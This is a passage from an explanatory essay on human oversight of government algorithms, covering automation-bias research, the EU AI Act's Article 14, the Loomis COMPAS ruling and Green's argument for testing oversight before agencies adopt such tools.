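A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying. People who had told the researchers a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, mostly because they missed fewer errors.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of these arrangements. Participants caught 82 percent of copying mistakes, such as two swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot. In one table the AI's figure was right for a technical reason, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it. Agency reviewers may similarly catch a wrong date of birth but miss a badly chosen outcome measure.

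### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The areas that can make a system high-risk include public benefits, law enforcement and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). Article 14 is unusual among such laws because it names a cognitive bias. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires providers to supply a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

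- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Knowing about a bias does little to protect people who seldom notice it in themselves, as the loaded-dice study showed. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine. Letting reviewers override a recommendation helps only if they can tell when to do so.

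Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, which develops the system, rather than the deployer, the court or agency that uses it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which predates the July amendments, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for reducing automation bias as asymmetric. A provider can add an on-screen notice about automation bias, but only the deployer controls reviewers' caseloads.

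For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as a face, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20 percent of wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 4 percent. If the same close resemblance misleads both reviewers, the figure could be almost 20 percent. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement and border agencies from the second check where it considers that check disproportionate.

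The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet bind courts and agencies. An amending regulation postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems in the listed areas. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems*.

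Regulators still have to decide what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has an override button and a training manual. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and only an experiment could show whether they can.

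### The Loomis warning and American state rules

In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing if the presentence report carried a written warning. The warning tells judges that:

- the company treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs each factor
- the scores describe groups of offenders and can't single out one person as high-risk
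- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- the tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin

The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Vaccaro and Waldo tested a version of the warning on lay participants and detected no effect.

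Green sees a contradiction in the ruling. A score has to change some sentences to improve them, so there is no reason to show it to a judge if it may only accompany a sentence that the judge would have given anyway. The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, because the reasons in a file often support a range of sentences. The seriousness of a crime might justify anything from four to seven years, and a score could move the judge within that range while other reasons still supported the result. But then the rule gives little protection, since a judge can find independent reasons for almost any sentence in the range.

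American states have continued to pass rules for their own agencies. According to Spatola, the frameworks for government AI in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana include inventories of systems, impact assessments, central governance bodies and duties of human review. An older Washington State law, which Green quotes, allows agencies to use facial recognition in decisions with serious effects only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". Spatola worries that agencies can satisfy such laws by having a reviewer present, even if the reviewer lacks the time or independence to exercise judgement.

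### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasized the reviewer's discretion, including all ten documents about American risk tools. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

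Green argues that these policies fail in two ways. They require people to recognize and correct bad algorithmic output, which, on most of the evidence, people can't do reliably. And because the policies appear to solve the problem, they make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they should have improved or rejected.

Agencies usually buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is part of why review is difficult. Some guidance makes this worse by treating frequent agreement with the tool as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its predictions. Reviewers should seldom override a very accurate tool, so pressure to disagree more often would produce mistakes.

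The second argument is about blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies that had produced the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Even a very good reviewer can't make up for that error rate. If the system produces 100 matches, of which 4 are right, and a reviewer accepts all 4 and catches 90 percent of the wrong ones, about 10 wrong matches still get through. Roughly 70 percent of the matches that pass human review are then wrong.

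### What discretion is for

Defenders of human discretion can accept much of this, because their case doesn't depend on officials being good forecasters. A judge deciding bail weighs the risk of a missed court date against a person's liberty, and sentencing also involves blame and mercy. A tool can estimate the risk without settling how much weight it should get. Rules will also fail some people whose situations nobody foresaw, and those people need an official who can listen to them and has the authority to depart from the rule.

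Taking discretion away from judges gives it to whoever decides which scores lead to which recommendation. In Dane County, the people who wrote the release matrix chose a stricter rule than the judge's own.

Green accepts most of the values behind this argument. Green's proposal would keep people in control of decisions that require a lot of discretion, and would let an algorithm play a part only if rigorous research showed a benefit. The disagreement is about how seeing a score affects a reviewer's judgement, and whether having a reviewer can justify using a poor tool.

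On the first point, the evidence supports some premises on each side. Reviewers often have relevant information that a tool lacks. Allegheny's screeners could consult the correct records when the tool received false zeros, and the teams in Colorado knew what the latest report alleged. Noticing such facts doesn't require special skill at prediction, which weakens Green's argument that people can't check a system that predicts better than they do. Beck and colleagues' participants were good at this kind of checking and poor at the harder kind.

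It is much less certain that reviewers use their additional knowledge well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that only about 10 percent of the bail judges they studied did better than the tool. Even so, Green's claim that the "vast majority" of research shows people unable to oversee algorithms is too strong. Green gives the Allegheny findings only half a sentence, and the claim predates the child protection trials in which access to a score was followed by less harm. However, those trials compared workers with and without a score, so they don't show how often workers caught the tool's mistakes.

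The evidence also casts doubt on the defenders' assumption that a reviewer can consider a risk score and still balance the law's other aims as before. Risk information seems to have changed that balance for Green and Chen's lay participants and for the judges in Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment, though both groups decided cases from written descriptions.

Green's claim about false assurance rests on examples such as Loomis and Detroit, where courts and officials used human review to defend a tool. These examples can't show how many agencies would have rejected a bad tool without a human-review rule, and Green doesn't compare places with and without such rules.

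### Requiring evidence first

Green proposes that agencies be required to prove that human oversight works instead of assuming it does. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify its use in writing. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the tool is accurate and open to inspection, and that people can work with it. Researchers would test how people use the tool, first with lay people and then with practitioners, before anyone used it on a real case. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. None of the policies Green examined required agencies to test people and the algorithm together before adoption.

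How hard such a duty would be to meet depends on what the agency has to prove. If it has to prove better outcomes, few tools could pass. In Dane County, a study of 1,891 cases estimated that the judge made 1.8 fewer mistakes per 100 defendants with the printout, but the margin of error was about seven. Shrinking that margin to 1.8 would take about 15 times as many cases, or roughly 28,000. The full trial took two and a half years to enrol about a sixth of that number.

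Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes is much cheaper, because researchers can plant the mistakes. If practitioners reviewed 200 files with wrong scores and caught 60 percent of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. An agency can't give reviewers false scores for families with open cases, so the files would have to be old or invented, and reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do at work. Researchers would also have to include correct scores, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every score would appear to catch every mistake without making any errors.

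Experiments with lay people are a weaker guide because, although they can reveal that a screen is confusing, participants lack the caller's account, the lawyers' arguments and the fear of public blame that affect real decisions. Green recommends them as a first step because they are quick, and wants agencies to keep monitoring their staff after adopting a tool, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities. One early test isn't enough because the way people use a tool can change. In Virginia, judges paid less attention to the sentencing tool over the years.
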